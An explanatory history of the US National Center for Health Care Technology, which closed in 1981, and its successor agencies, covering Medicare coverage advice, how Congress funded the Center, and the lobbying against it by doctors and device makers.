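# The closure of the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1981 and the near-abolition of the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research in 1995

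## What were the two agencies created to do?

The United States Congress created the National Center for Health Care Technology (the National Center) in 1978 to assess whether medical treatments and devices work and to advise Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, on which ones to pay for. The National Center closed in October 1981, when Congress gave it no money. In 1989, Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) to pay for research on which treatments work and to sponsor written advice to doctors. In 1995, after spine surgeons campaigned against AHCPR, the House of Representatives voted for a budget without it. The agency survived with less money and a narrower job, and since 1999 it has been called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

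Both agencies supplied information, and neither could ban a drug, a device or an operation. They ran into trouble over what doctors, patients and insurers might do with that information.

### Treatments that spread before anyone tests them

In October 1961 Owen Wangensteen, a highly regarded professor of surgery at the University of Minnesota, passed a rubber balloon into the stomach of a lawyer with a duodenal ulcer, a sore in the first part of the small bowel. He pumped alcohol at −15°C through the balloon for about fifteen minutes. The cold was supposed to stop the stomach from making acid and spare the patient an operation. The lawyer's pain went away, the next two dozen patients did just as well, and Wangensteen published the results in May 1962. According to Fineberg's *Gastric Freezing*, the main manufacturer, a small refrigeration company in Minneapolis, had more than 300 American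 orders by the end of that year. Fineberg estimates that American doctors and hospitals bought about 2,500 machines, at around $1,800 for the leading make, and treated at least 25,000 people. The number of patients is rough because it assumes only ten per machine. Some doctors allegedly charged as much for a freezing as for removing part of the stomach.

Researchers working with dogs then found that the procedure mostly did not freeze the stomach wall, and that where patches of tissue did freeze, they died. By 1964 doctors were reporting ulcers or bleeding in one patient in ten, and two deaths. Most doctors gave up the treatment, and its use in the United States had largely ended by 1966. A large randomized trial had begun in 1963, but its negative results were not published until 1969.

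Fineberg insists that this was no crackpot scheme. A gifted surgeon had a plausible theory, a good deal of animal work and delighted patients, and the manufacturer hardly had to do any selling. But no one ran a controlled trial early enough to matter. No law required one, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already judged new drugs, did not get comparable power over devices until 1976. Foote (1987), in *Assessing Medical Technology Assessment*, points out that even with that power, the FDA considers only whether a particular product is safe and effective, not what it costs or how it compares with its rivals. The FDA does not review operations that need no new product.

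Foote argues that the market does not fill the gap either. Trials are slow and expensive, competitors can learn from the results for free, and a company that finds a fault in its own device may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. As a result, little money goes to assessment. In *The Scope of U.S. Medical Technology Assessment*, Goodman estimated that Americans spent $384.3 billion on health care in 1984 and at most $1.3 billion, about a third of one percent of that, on assessment of every kind. About $1.1 billion of the assessment money went to clinical trials, and drug companies paid for perhaps $750 million of those. Goodman thought medical and surgical procedures and treatments already in wide use got too little attention.

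In *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology*, a study of the National Center's short life, Blumenthal (1983) argues that when patients get too much of a treatment, it is mainly because doctors order too much of it, so a government that wants to solve the problem has to change what doctors decide.

There is a reasonable case against slowing the adoption of new treatments. Doctors can adopt bad treatments, but they can also neglect good ones, and Fineberg warns that any general policy of doing so will prevent some mistakes like gastric freezing but also delay treatments that help. Devices pose a further problem, which the National Health Policy Forum's briefing paper *Medicare Coverage and Technology Diffusion* (1998) calls a catch-22. Makers often improve a device by watching doctors use it, but doctors may not use it until insurers pay for it, and insurers want to see that it works before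 they pay.

### "Reasonable and necessary"

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it listed broad categories of care, such as hospital stays, rather than individual treatments. It set one general limit in Section 1862 of the Social Security Act, which bars payment for items and services that "are not reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury".

For decades nobody precisely defined "reasonable and necessary." In 1989 the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare in both periods, proposed a fuller rule that included a controversial cost-effectiveness element. A modest attempt to finalize the rule failed in 1996. According to the National Health Policy Forum, local doctors historically largely decided what counted as reasonable and necessary.

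A coverage decision determines whether Medicare or an insurer will pay for a treatment, not how much. HCFA left most of these decisions to the private insurance companies it hired to process claims. Each company decided for its own area, so Medicare could pay for a treatment in one place and refuse it in the next. This was confusing, but it meant a new device could be covered in some places even if others refused it. HCFA could also make a national decision, which bound all the companies. The National Health Policy Forum has said that a national refusal can be a "death sentence" for a technology. Medicare still uses the same standard and the same split between national and local decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Coverage* (2025).

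Before 1978 HCFA had no dependable way of finding out whether a treatment met the standard. Its officials asked doctors in the Public Health Service, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the government's medical research institutes), or specialists elsewhere. Blumenthal reports that the advice often came slowly or varied in quality. One former HCFA official called the process "ripe for suit or scandal". Members of the House gave the National Center the power to advise on payment because they hoped its advice would be faster and better.

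### How a finding costs someone money

Health technology assessment is the study of whether a drug, device or procedure is safe, works and is worth its cost, and of its wider effects, including ethical and social ones. The National Center's founding law applied the word "technology" to "any discrete and identifiable regimen or modality used to diagnose and treat illness", which includes operations and courses of exercises as well as scanners.

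Blumenthal distinguishes producing new knowledge, chiefly through trials, from "knowledge processing", which means collecting what researchers already know, checking it, and getting it to the people who need it. Regulation, meaning direct control over how doctors use a treatment, is a further step. A summary of the evidence doesn't impose that control, but its effect on the people who sell the treatment can be close to that of regulation, because it may determine whether anyone pays for it.

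Suppose a surgeon earns $2,000 for an implant operation and performs it 100 times a year, 40 of them on Medicare patients. An assessment that finds the operation unproven costs the surgeon nothing when it appears. But if HCFA then relies on it to refuse coverage, the surgeon could lose $80,000 a year, and the company that makes the implant could lose up to 40 sales a year for every such surgeon. The 40 percent share is plausible, since Foote put the government's share of medical technology purchases, direct and indirect, at over 40 percent in the 1980s.

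A clinical practice guideline, which is published advice to clinicians and patients on how to treat a condition, works more slowly. AHCPR released 19 of them between 1992 and 1996, according to the timeline on AHRQ's website. Guidelines aren't binding, but if one advises waiting instead of operating, some doctors will refer fewer patients for surgery and some patients will decline it. An insurer that doesn't want to pay for the operation can also cite the federal agency's advice.

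Favorable findings are also worth money to companies. After 1983, when Congress began setting Medicare's hospital payments in advance, companies came to see that they needed evidence to persuade the government and private insurers to cover their products. Still, people who lose from an unfavorable finding know at once that it hurts them, while a patient who avoids a useless operation may never hear about the finding.

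### Authorization and appropriation

What happened to both agencies depended on the two steps Congress uses to fund programs like these. An authorization is a law that permits a program to exist and often caps its spending. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorization does not itself provide money. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress normally passes each year.

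Suppose Congress creates a Bureau of Ladder Safety and authorizes it to spend up to $10 million a year for three years. The bureau now exists in law but has no money. In the first year Congress appropriates $3 million, so the bureau can spend only that much. In the second year the ladder makers complain, and Congress appropriates $1 million. In the third it appropriates nothing. The founding law and the bureau's legal duties remain in force, but the bureau shuts because it cannot pay its staff and may not use money that Congress appropriated for other purposes. Conversely, if the three-year authorization expires but Congress still appropriates $3 million, the bureau can carry on.

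An agency's opponents often find it easier to attack its funding in the yearly spending bill than to attack the law that authorizes it. They do not have to win an argument about whether the agency should exist, they can concentrate on the members who write the bill, and they can try again the next year if they fail. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget request, can also cut what a department asks for before Congress sees the figure. In 1981 Congress renewed the National Center's authorization but then appropriated no money for it.

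### From 1968 to AHRQ

Federal research on how health care works is older than either agency. By 1968 federal health spending had reached $15 billion, five times the level of 1960, mostly because of Medicare and Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. President Lyndon Johnson had ordered the health department to set up a research center that would look for ways to improve the system's performance. The National Academies' *The National Center for Health Services Research* describes the center's difficult first decade. The center had no authority over the neighboring agencies whose research it was supposed to coordinate. Its budget peaked at $56.1 million in 1972, and by 1978 its budget had less than 40 percent of the purchasing power it had in 1970.

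Pressure for a body concerned with treatments themselves came largely from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research staff inside Congress that began work in 1974. OTA wrote reports for members and made no formal recommendations on legislative policy, so it came into conflict with few people. But in 1976 its health program recommended that the executive branch centralize technology assessment, and two years later Congress created the National Center. NIH, which ran its own trials and expert conferences, now had a small competitor in the same department.

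The sequence of bodies, with their confusingly similar names, runs as follows:

- 1968: The health department opens the National Center for Health Services Research and Development. Its subject is mainly how to organize, staff and pay for care.
- 1973–75: After two changes of name it becomes the National Center for Health Services Research.
- 1978: Congress creates the National Center for Health Care Technology as a separate body.
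- 1981: The National Center for Health Care Technology closes. The Office of Health Technology Assessment, a small unit inside the National Center for Health Services Research, carries on advising HCFA.
- 1984: Congress adds "Health Care Technology Assessment" to the name of the surviving center.
- 1989: Congress raises that center to a full agency, AHCPR.
- 1999: Congress renames AHCPR as AHRQ.

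AHRQ's list of its predecessors leaves out the National Center for Health Care Technology, which is formally correct because AHCPR grew out of the 1968 research center. The Office of Health Technology Assessment inherited the National Center's job of advising Medicare, but in a much reduced form. It had $700,000 to spend in 1985, and Foote describes it as answering HCFA's questions about safety and efficacy, with far less independence than the National Center had. AHCPR took over the office in 1989 and ran it alongside two larger undertakings, the research program and the guidelines.

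## What did the National Center do between 1979 and 1981?

Congress told the National Center to pay for new research, publish what researchers already knew, and advise Medicare on what to cover. It then supplied about a tenth of the money it had authorized. Advising Medicare was the only job the Center did on anything like the intended scale.

### Two bills, one law

The original plan was for a larger body. On January 31, 1978, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts and three colleagues introduced S. 2466, a bill to create the National Institutes of Health Care Research, modeled on NIH. It would have absorbed two existing federal centers, one for health statistics and one for research on health services, and added a third to evaluate medical technology. The Senate Committee on Human Resources' *National Institutes of Health Care Research Act of 1978* (1978) records a hearing a week later,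 at which Kennedy argued that biomedical research had also been neglected until public money and careful institution-building rescued it. He wanted the same for research on health care.

The hearing record lists David Blumenthal, who wrote the main study of the National Center, as a physician on the subcommittee's majority staff. He had therefore worked for the bill's sponsor, although he is frank about how little the Center achieved in two of its three jobs.

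In its report on the bill, *The National Institutes of Health Care Research Act of 1978* (1978), the same Senate committee agreed with the common complaint that discoveries take too long to reach patients. But it also worried that some treatments spread too fast. It blamed several pressures, including the public's belief that new technology meant better care and insurers' practice of reimbursing hospitals for their costs without asking what a new machine added.

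Critics of the bill objected that NIH already did this work. By the committee's figure, NIH was running over $100 million worth of clinical trials. Critics pointed out that its heart institute was already studying coronary bypass surgery, which the bill's supporters repeatedly cited as a reason for a new center. They also asked why a center whose findings would not be binding needed new legal powers.

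The committee replied that the new center's work would be "complementary". NIH and the other agencies would go on evaluating particular treatments, while the center would draw on hospital administrators and regulators as well as scientists to help the health department decide which treatments most needed study. Blumenthal adds that NIH did not regard social and economic effects as part of its mission, and that it employed no economists when the National Center opened. This is a good answer on costs and priorities, but a weaker one on trials of safety and efficacy, where the final law gave the National Center powers that NIH already had.

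Kennedy's plan shrank as it moved through Congress. His own rewrite cut total new funding for the bill's programs in 1979 from $58.8 million to $28.4 million, according to a summary titled *Amended Version of S. 2466*. The House meanwhile passed its own version, and in October 1978 a conference committee of both chambers merged the two. In *Conference Language on Patent Policy*, a memo to colleagues at NIH, Houser (1978) passed on the conferees' report, which compares the bills clause by clause.

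The conferees took the council of experts, the power to issue model standards and the yearly lists of new technologies from the Senate bill. They took the National Center's name and the clause on payment from the House bill; the Senate bill had no such clause. The House had wanted to require the National Center to make recommendations on payment under Medicare and Medicaid, but the conferees changed the clause to say that the Center "may" make recommendations, including on "reimbursement policy".

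The Senate committee had promised that the model standards would not bind private doctors or determine what Medicare paid for, but the House wanted advice on what Medicare should pay for. Because the merger made the same small office responsible for both the standards and the advice, a doctor could reasonably suspect that a model standard would soon become a payment rule. Blumenthal reports that important outside groups did come to see the National Center as a regulator of sorts.

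The conferees also told the National Center both to increase scrutiny of new and existing treatments and to speed up the adoption of those that had proved worthwhile. Their bill, the U.S. Congress's *Health Services Research, Health Statistics, and Health Care Technology Act of 1978* (1978), became Public Law 95-623 on November 9.

### Eleven cents on the dollar

The law authorized $15 million for the first year, $25 million for the second and $33 million for the third, a total of $73 million. Congress appropriated $7.8 million over those three years, about 11% of the amount authorized.

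The National Center's funding problems began under President Jimmy Carter, although his administration was broadly sympathetic to it. Carter's OMB repeatedly cut the health department's funding requests for the center, and the appropriations committees generally cut them further. For the first year, the department asked Congress to move some of NIH's money to the National Center, and Congress refused. A former appropriations aide told Blumenthal that a senator needed "a pretty damn interesting reason" to put money into a new program.

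The Senate committee had partly foreseen this when it argued for Kennedy's larger organization. It warned that research centers placed in the office of the Assistant Secretary for Health might not get the staff or appropriations their work justified. The final law dropped the larger organization and put the National Center under the Assistant Secretary's supervision. It's hard to say how much difference this made, since money was tight everywhere. But Blumenthal describes a vicious circle in which busy senior officials gave a tiny program low priority, which kept it tiny.

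The National Center was never officially allocated more than 20 staff, but its director, Seymour Perry, obtained the services of 39 people, which Blumenthal credits to "creative management". The law may have helped, because it allowed the National Center to bring in up to 15 outside experts. Perry also knew the department well. In 1978 he was the NIH official responsible for getting research results into medical practice, and Houser addressed her memos on the new law to him.

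### New research

Congress expected most of the money to go to research. The law directed the National Center to fund health technology assessments and related studies. It also called for three research centers at universities or similar institutions, to open by September 1981 if practicable. For any grant or contract with direct costs above $35,000, outside experts had to review the scientific merit and the advisory council had to give its view.

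By the fall of 1981 the National Center was supporting about 20 projects at a total cost of about $2 million a year, or roughly $100,000 each. Blumenthal calls this program "minuscule". NIH spent more than $136 million on clinical trials in 1979.

A project of that size can pay for an economic analysis or a careful review of past studies, but not a large trial. During the debate over the bill, critics had estimated that a seven-year study of electronic fetal monitoring in five hospitals would cost $20 million, more than twice what the National Center received during its existence. The National Center could not afford large trials, so the fear that it would duplicate NIH's largely did not come true.

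Another way to get research done was to influence how richer agencies spent their money. Blumenthal reads the law as letting the National Center set priorities for technology research anywhere in the department. It never tried to use this power on NIH, probably because its leaders expected NIH to fight and did not expect the secretary of the department to take their side. The conferees had not made this easier, because they wanted the department to coordinate its research but also said that NIH and other agencies had to remain free to do the studies their own programs required.

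### Publishing what researchers already knew

The second job was cheaper and produced visible results sooner. It had three main parts.

The National Center compiled what Blumenthal describes as the first known list of technologies on the verge of widespread use. Every year the heads of NIH, the FDA, the Center for Disease Control and HCFA had to tell the National Center which technologies they knew were being developed and were likely to reach medical practice. The list was meant to help decide what to study first, so that officials might notice a technology like the gastric freezing machine while only a few hospitals had it.

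The National Center and NIH also co-sponsored several "consensus conferences", where selected experts from around the country met to judge a treatment. The experts considered costs and cost-effectiveness as well as safety and efficacy.

The part that caused the most trouble was the power to issue model standards, and this belonged to the National Council on Health Care Technology, the advisory body that Congress created alongside the National Center. The secretary appointed 18 members. Congress specified the mix:

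- six people distinguished in medicine, engineering or science, at least two of them from companies that developed or made medical technology
- two physicians
- two hospital administrators
- two economists
- two lawyers
- one ethicist
- three members of the public, to represent consumers

Nine officials also sat on the council, including the heads of NIH, the FDA and HCFA. The seats for industry were a late addition. The Senate committee's version had four members of the public, no ethicist and no guaranteed place for a manufacturer. With those seats added, the device companies could not say that Congress had excluded them. The council had held its first meeting by mid-July 1979.

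The law required the council to develop "exemplary standards, norms, and criteria" for the use of particular technologies, where appropriate and practicable, and to publish them through the National Library of Medicine. The council first had to consult public and private bodies. A norm might, for example, have described which patients with headaches should have a brain scan. The Senate committee hoped such advice would help doctors make better decisions and be useful to federal, state and local officials.

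The council never issued any standards. The American Medical Association, the main organization of American doctors, still singled out the council's power to issue them for attack, and Congress removed that power in 1981. The unused power thus hurt the National Center politically. It is impossible to know whether the standards would have been any good, or whether doctors would have followed them.

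### How a coverage question traveled

The Center's third job was to advise HCFA on whether treatments met Medicare's "reasonable and necessary" rule. This advice replaced the informal inquiries HCFA had relied on. The Assistant Secretary for Health and the HCFA administrator signed a memorandum of understanding that set out in detail who would do what.

Therapeutic apheresis for rheumatoid arthritis is one real example. In apheresis, a machine draws blood from the patient, takes out a component that may be doing harm, and returns the rest. Doctors were starting to use it against rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, and its use was growing quickly. The question moved through the government in four steps:

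1. HCFA had to decide whether Medicare should pay for this use of apheresis, and asked the Public Health Service for advice.
2. The National Center took charge of the request and coordinated an assessment on behalf of the whole Public Health Service, which included NIH and the FDA. This meant collecting and weighing existing evidence. It did not mean starting a new trial.
3. The resulting opinion went back to HCFA. An opinion could advise against paying for a treatment altogether, or only for particular uses.
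4. HCFA made the decision. Ruth Hanft, a senior official in the health department, stressed that "our opinion is advisory and HCFA does not have to accept it".

A departmental committee that Perry chaired could resolve disagreements between agencies. Blumenthal says people considered the committee highly successful on payment questions, but it had almost no effect on how the department divided its research money.

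The National Center changed the second step most, because one office was now responsible for getting an answer. That answer could affect a good deal of spending. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also examined the same procedure in *The Safety, Efficacy, and Cost Effectiveness of Therapeutic Apheresis* (1983), part of a wider study of medical technology and Medicare's costs.

Medicare's handling of heart transplants was much less orderly, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *The Forgotten Coverage with Evidence* (2015). In November 1979 Medicare began to pay for transplants at Stanford, based on a fairly favorable Public Health Service study of Stanford's results. HCFA treated this coverage as provisional and kept studying the matter. Then, in March 1980, an administrative law judge, who hears appeals over individual claims, approved payment for a transplant at the University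 of Arizona. HCFA's central policy staff had no control over that decision. HCFA excluded heart transplants from Medicare starting June 13, 1980, and in January 1981 it announced a study of them in close cooperation with the National Center.

Good results at Stanford were weak evidence about what other hospitals could achieve, so there was good reason for further study. But that study would take time, and the National Center closed nine months after the announcement. The episode also shows that the four-step process, though it could improve the advice HCFA's policy staff received, could not stop a judge from deciding a case first.

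### The record

By Perry's count, the National Center answered more than 70 requests from Medicare for information or opinions. It also cleared a backlog of several dozen questions that had been waiting for the Public Health Service when the center opened. About 40 percent of its opinions advised against payment, and HCFA followed its advice in nearly all cases.

Blumenthal finds it surprising that the National Center did best at the job closest to regulation. He thinks this was because the job was useful to the rest of the department. Officials who needed to save money could see that the advice might help, and HCFA could share the blame for unpopular decisions with the Center. Even officials at HIMA, the device makers' trade group, privately conceded that Medicare would make such decisions anyway and that the Center had made the process better and more open.

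HCFA and the National Center agreed almost every time, perhaps because HCFA found the advice persuasive. HCFA may also have welcomed expert backing for refusals it wanted to make anyway. But most of the opinions did not oppose payment, so the National Center was hardly a device for turning down claims.

The Center's coverage advice was cheap. It took up 30 to 40 percent of the yearly budget. If that share held throughout, the advice cost a total of $2.3 million to $3.1 million, or around $40,000 a request.

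### How much did it save?

Blumenthal reports that some of these coverage decisions "were credited with saving" Medicare between $100 million and several billion dollars. He cites two studies from 1981 that were unpublished at the time he cited them, one by the School of Public Health at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one by the Center for the Analysis of Health Practices at Harvard's School of Public Health. He does not explain how the two groups calculated the savings or which group produced which end of the range. The Harvard study's title refers only to recommendations against payment, so the study presumably left out any extra spending that resulted from recommendations in favor of it.

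A range this wide usually comes from different assumptions about the future. Suppose Medicare refuses to pay for an operation that costs $5,000. If 2,000 patients a year would have had it, and the analyst counts one year, the saving is $10 million. If 20,000 patients a year would have had it, and the analyst counts ten years, the saving is $1 billion. If each of those patients gets another treatment for $3,000 instead, the saving falls from $1 billion to $400 million.

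Doctors may also abandon a treatment without pressure from an insurer, as they did with gastric freezing, and a ten-year forecast would then wrongly count savings for the years after they stopped using it. Giving the National Center all the credit for a refusal could also overstate its effect, because HCFA might have turned down some of the same treatments on the advice of the experts it used to consult.

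The lower figure of $100 million is believable. If the National Center gave an opinion on each of about 70 requests, roughly 28 opinions were negative, and each would have had to save an average of about $3.6 million. That isn't much for a program of Medicare's size, and a few expensive procedures could account for most of the $100 million. The total would also be more than 30 times what the advice cost. Savings of $3 billion would require an average of more than $100 million from each negative opinion, and there is little reason to accept that figure without the calculations behind it.

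Congress could have had a better record if the conferees had kept a provision in the House bill requiring a report within two years on the payment recommendations and what the department had done with them. Even a reliable savings figure would not have shown whether the advice was right, since refusing to pay for a treatment that works also saves money. To find that out, someone would have had to check how the treatments that Medicare refused turned out.

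## Why did the National Center lose its funding in 1981?

In August 1981 Congress renewed the National Center's authorization for three years, but it then gave the Center no money, so the Center closed in October. The Reagan administration wanted to close it, the main organizations of doctors and device makers had campaigned against it, and hardly anyone outside the government would fight to keep it. Yet its most threatening job, advising Medicare on what to pay for, soon resumed in another office.

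### Renewed in August, closed in October

The 1978 law authorized the Center only through September 1981. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, determined to cut federal spending and opposed to regulation, and his administration came out against renewing the authorization. The Senate, which now had a Republican majority, agreed. The House voted to renew it, largely because of Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired its subcommittee on health and the environment.

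It helped Waxman that the renewal was one small part of the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act, an enormous bill that changed programs from food stamps to airport grants. Blumenthal notes that on the House floor it accompanied a Medicaid proposal that state governors strongly supported. Before passing the bill, the House voted 217 to 211 to substitute text that Reagan endorsed for parts written by six of its committees. Waxman's parent committee, Energy and Commerce, is not among the six listed in Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 102*, an entry in a database of congressional votes, so the substitution seems not to have affected the renewal. The House passed the bill on June 26 by 232 to 193, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 104*.

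The House also prevailed in the conference with the Senate. The conferees' report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1981* (1981), is dated July 29, and the bill became law on August 13. The final text, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 97-35* (1981), changed the Center's duties in four main ways:

- The advisory council lost its power to develop "exemplary standards, norms, and criteria" for using a technology. It could now develop only "information".
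- The Center could not "unreasonably inhibit the innovation of new technologies".
- The Center could not duplicate the work of other parts of the health department, and it had to take account of relevant studies at NIH, the FDA and elsewhere.
- Advice on payment, which had been optional, became compulsory and "a priority of the Center".

The first change met a demand of the American Medical Association (AMA), the second addressed a worry of the device makers, and the third addressed a complaint from NIH. By contrast, the fourth strengthened the function that came closest to regulation.

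The law authorized $3 million for fiscal year 1982, which began on October 1, 1981, then $4 million and $5 million for the next two years. Blumenthal calls this total of $12 million a drastic reduction from the $73 million originally authorized and argues that it undercut the Center's research. But the Center had actually received an average of $2.6 million a year, so it could have grown a little if Congress had paid out the new amounts.

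Congress gave the Center no money. OMB had refused to approve any for it in Reagan's 1982 budget, and the health secretary, Richard Schweiker, did not appeal the decision, though he could have. The appropriations committees, anxious to avoid a veto, adopted the administration's recommendation. Near the end, Waxman offered a House floor amendment to fund the Center from NIH's 1981 appropriation, but it failed.

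Waxman could win the first fight and lose the second because they called for different things. Renewing the authorization spent no money, so it was a fairly cheap concession in a bargain over a huge bill. To get actual dollars, Waxman had to persuade the House to add money that the president had not requested, or to take it from another agency. The $3 million he needed was less than a tenth of one percent of NIH's budget in 1979. But NIH had spent thirty years learning how to rally its friends in Congress and the universities whenever anyone reached for its money. When the new fiscal year began, the Center had legal duties that ran to 1984 and no way to pay anyone to perform them. (Foote dates the closure to 1982, possibly because that was the fiscal year without funding.)

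### The doctors' case

The AMA had opposed the National Center since 1978, arguing that it would interfere with medical practice. In 1981 it formally opposed the Center's renewal. It did not think the Center, its council or any other government body was competent to evaluate treatments. One AMA official said that nothing in history suggested that any group "other than the profession can come to grips with efficacy decisions".

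This was partly a claim about knowledge. A study can find that an operation does no good on average, but the surgeon has to decide about one patient, who may be older or sicker than the people in the study. Blumenthal, who was sympathetic to the Center, concedes that regulating treatments is technically difficult because a regulator would need to know how to use them in a vast range of complicated situations.

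The AMA also portrayed the Center as a first step toward government control of doctors' daily work. Even if the Center only gave advice, hospitals, insurers, courts and state regulators could all use it, and Blumenthal thinks the AMA and the device makers were right to expect it to influence them. A patient's lawyer, for instance, might have cited a federal "norm" in court as proof that a doctor had been careless. The AMA therefore had some reason to attack the council's power to issue standards, even though the council had never used it.

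Either side of this dispute can cite the gastric freezing episode. Doctors gave up the treatment without any federal office to tell them to, but only after thousands of patients had undergone it.

Unlike the AMA, the American College of Physicians, an organization of specialists in internal medicine, defended the Center at a House hearing in 1981. Perry, the Center's former director, reports in a journal piece, *Editorial Introduction* (1985), that both organizations later ran their own assessment programs. The AMA's program was consistent with its view that the profession should do the assessing. But Perry points out that private organizations choose topics that reflect their constituents' interests, and a medical society's members may earn their living from the treatment under review.

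### The device makers' case

The Health Industry Manufacturers Association (HIMA), which represented about 450 device companies, argued that a misguided evaluation could stifle innovation or badly damage a small new company whose survival depended on one product. A large manufacturer could survive until a better trial reversed an unfavorable assessment based on early results, but a company with a single implant might run out of money first.

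The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Policies and the Medical Devices Industry* (1984) counted about 3,500 manufacturers with more than 200,000 employees. It found that the industry's sales, adjusted for inflation, had grown sixfold between 1958 and 1983. The industry as a whole was plainly not in distress, but total sales reveal little about how the smallest firms were doing. The Senate Labor and Human Resources Committee had requested the study in early 1982, partly out of concern that the FDA's new rules for devices were harming innovation and small companies.

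HIMA also wanted Congress to end the Center's yearly list of emerging technologies. The list could alert assessors, and perhaps cautious buyers, to a device while its makers were still improving it.

HIMA publicly opposed any renewal of the Center, although its officials privately accepted the Center's advice on Medicare coverage. One HIMA staff member said, "let's get the best information". Coverage advice was the part of the Center's work most likely to reduce a company's sales, but without it HCFA would still have to decide which treatments to pay for, and would do so with worse information. By contrast, nothing would replace the list or the standards if Congress abolished them.

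Even years later, it was unclear whether the Center had been a regulator. Foote wrote in 1987 that it had "no real regulatory power", but wrote in *Managing the Medical Arms Race* (1992) that it had regulatory power. Blumenthal calls it "quasi-regulatory", which is probably the most accurate description, given how closely HCFA followed the Center's advice.

### Opponents inside the government

David Stockman, Reagan's new director of OMB, had opposed the Center as a Republican congressman on the House committee that considered its founding bill. According to Blumenthal, people heard Stockman call the Center and its supporters "latter-day Luddites", after the English workers who smashed textile machines. Colleagues at OMB claimed that he had decided to disband the Center before he took up his post.

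As a senator, Schweiker had cosponsored the legislation that created the Center, but he had strenuously opposed giving it any direct or indirect regulatory authority, including any role in coverage decisions. By 1981 he was the secretary responsible for defending the Center's budget, and its most successful work was advising on coverage, a role he had opposed.

Lynn Etheredge, who ran OMB's health branch, found it remarkable that such a small agency drew so much attention. Etheredge recalled that the Center became "a symbol of government and the future of health care regulation", and the AMA had worked to make it one. The Center had also made Medicare's coverage decisions more visible. HCFA had been refusing to pay for some treatments for years, but critics could now point to a specific office and its director.

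The rival at NIH was the Office of Medical Applications of Research, which NIH director Donald Fredrickson set up in 1977. For years NIH had resisted pressure from some members of Congress to interpret its research for practicing doctors. The new office was a cautious response, with six employees and a budget of $2 million. It worked only through consensus conferences and tried to avoid regulatory decisions. Its staff saw summarizing the scientific evidence on treatments as their job, and they described the National Center as a "post office" that passed NIH's data on to other officials.

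Junior NIH staff privately volunteered to congressional staff that the Center was an unnecessary piece of bureaucracy that the government could cut for efficiency. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the Center's renewal, then quoted these remarks in public to justify his opposition. He wrongly attributed them to Fredrickson, the country's leading medical research official. Hatch's staff was working closely with HIMA and the AMA, and Hatch insisted in conference on removing the words "norms, standards, and criteria".

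The Center's director, Seymour Perry, had come from the same part of NIH. His title in August 1978 was Associate Director for Medical Applications of Research, according to a letter in the hearing record of the Senate Committee on Human Resources.

The charge of duplication was only partly fair. Both offices ran consensus conferences, but the NIH office did not handle Medicare's questions. Answering a coverage question often requires choosing between one university researcher's data and another's. One NIH official told Blumenthal that the idea of having to make such a choice was "an alien thing" there.

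### Perry's explanation and Blumenthal's

Perry's 1982 account of the closure describes how industry and the medical organizations helped to close the Center. Blumenthal, writing in 1983, agrees that these groups worked hard and effectively, but argues that their opposition does not fully explain the closure, because the Center was already weak. It had little money, a rival in its own department and busy superiors who gave it little attention. It also had no organized groups willing to lobby for it. His evidence includes 1981 interviews with officials at OMB, NIH, the health department and the White House science office.

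Both men had a stake in the matter. Perry had lost his agency, and a director may find it easier to blame powerful outsiders than the agency's failure to win support. Blumenthal had worked for the Senate subcommittee that promoted the original bill. Some of the evidence does not depend on either man's account.

The AMA and HIMA formally opposed renewing the Center, but Congress renewed it. The only concession they can be shown to have won, through Hatch, was the removal of a power that nobody had used. The Center lost its funding in the appropriation, and Blumenthal's account of that decision is mostly about OMB, Schweiker's silence and the committees' fear of a veto. If lobbying by doctors and manufacturers had been enough by itself, Congress should have ended the Center in conference, where their ally Hatch was negotiating. They may also have lobbied against the appropriation, but the administration's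 opposition was clearly the more immediate cause.

The timing also supports Blumenthal's account. The Center's money problems began under Carter, well before the 1981 lobbying campaign, and if Stockman had made up his mind before taking office, nobody needed to lobby him that year. The second point is weaker because it rests on his colleagues' recollections. He also formed his view in 1978, when the AMA and HIMA were already arguing against the founding bill, so they may have influenced him then.

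The need to save money only partly explains the Center's closure. The NIH office had a budget of about $2 million, not much below the Center's yearly average, and it came through Reagan's first budget unharmed. The two offices did overlapping work in the same department, so if the administration had been looking for small programs to cut, both should have been in danger. But the NIH office belonged to a popular institution that largely escaped cuts, and outside groups did not expect its conferences to change what anyone did. An industry representative said that NIH was too "amorphous" to raise much expectation of a result. Because the office differed from the Center in both respects, the comparison cannot show whether Perry's or Blumenthal's explanation is better. The office could have survived because NIH was powerful or because outside groups expected its work to have little effect.

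The Center also had little organized support. Julius Richmond, the Assistant Secretary for Health when Congress created it, recalled that he "didn't see any great pressure from constituent groups" to act on the problem. In the fall of 1981 the health insurers Blue Cross and Mutual of Omaha made what Blumenthal calls brief and hesitant efforts to organize support for the appropriation. Insurers could gain from the Center's opinions, but any insurer could read them whether or not it had lobbied for the Center, so each had a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Medicare's savings were spread even more thinly, across millions of people who had probably never heard of the Center.

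Blumenthal's broader explanation fits this evidence better, but Perry's helps explain why the White House took such trouble over an office that cost less than $3 million a year. The AMA and HIMA had spent three years describing the Center as a threat to doctors' independence and to new inventions, and the administration saw it in much the same way. The two groups' campaign helped make the Center a target, and it was easy to defund because so few people would notice a loss. A second-term Carter administration, facing the same lobby, would probably have kept the Center open on a small budget, but there is no way to check.

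### Why the advice on coverage came back

The Center's research program and council ended when it closed, but the coverage advice soon resumed. Medicare's law still limited payment to "reasonable and necessary" care, so HCFA kept receiving questions about new treatments and needed medical advice to answer them.

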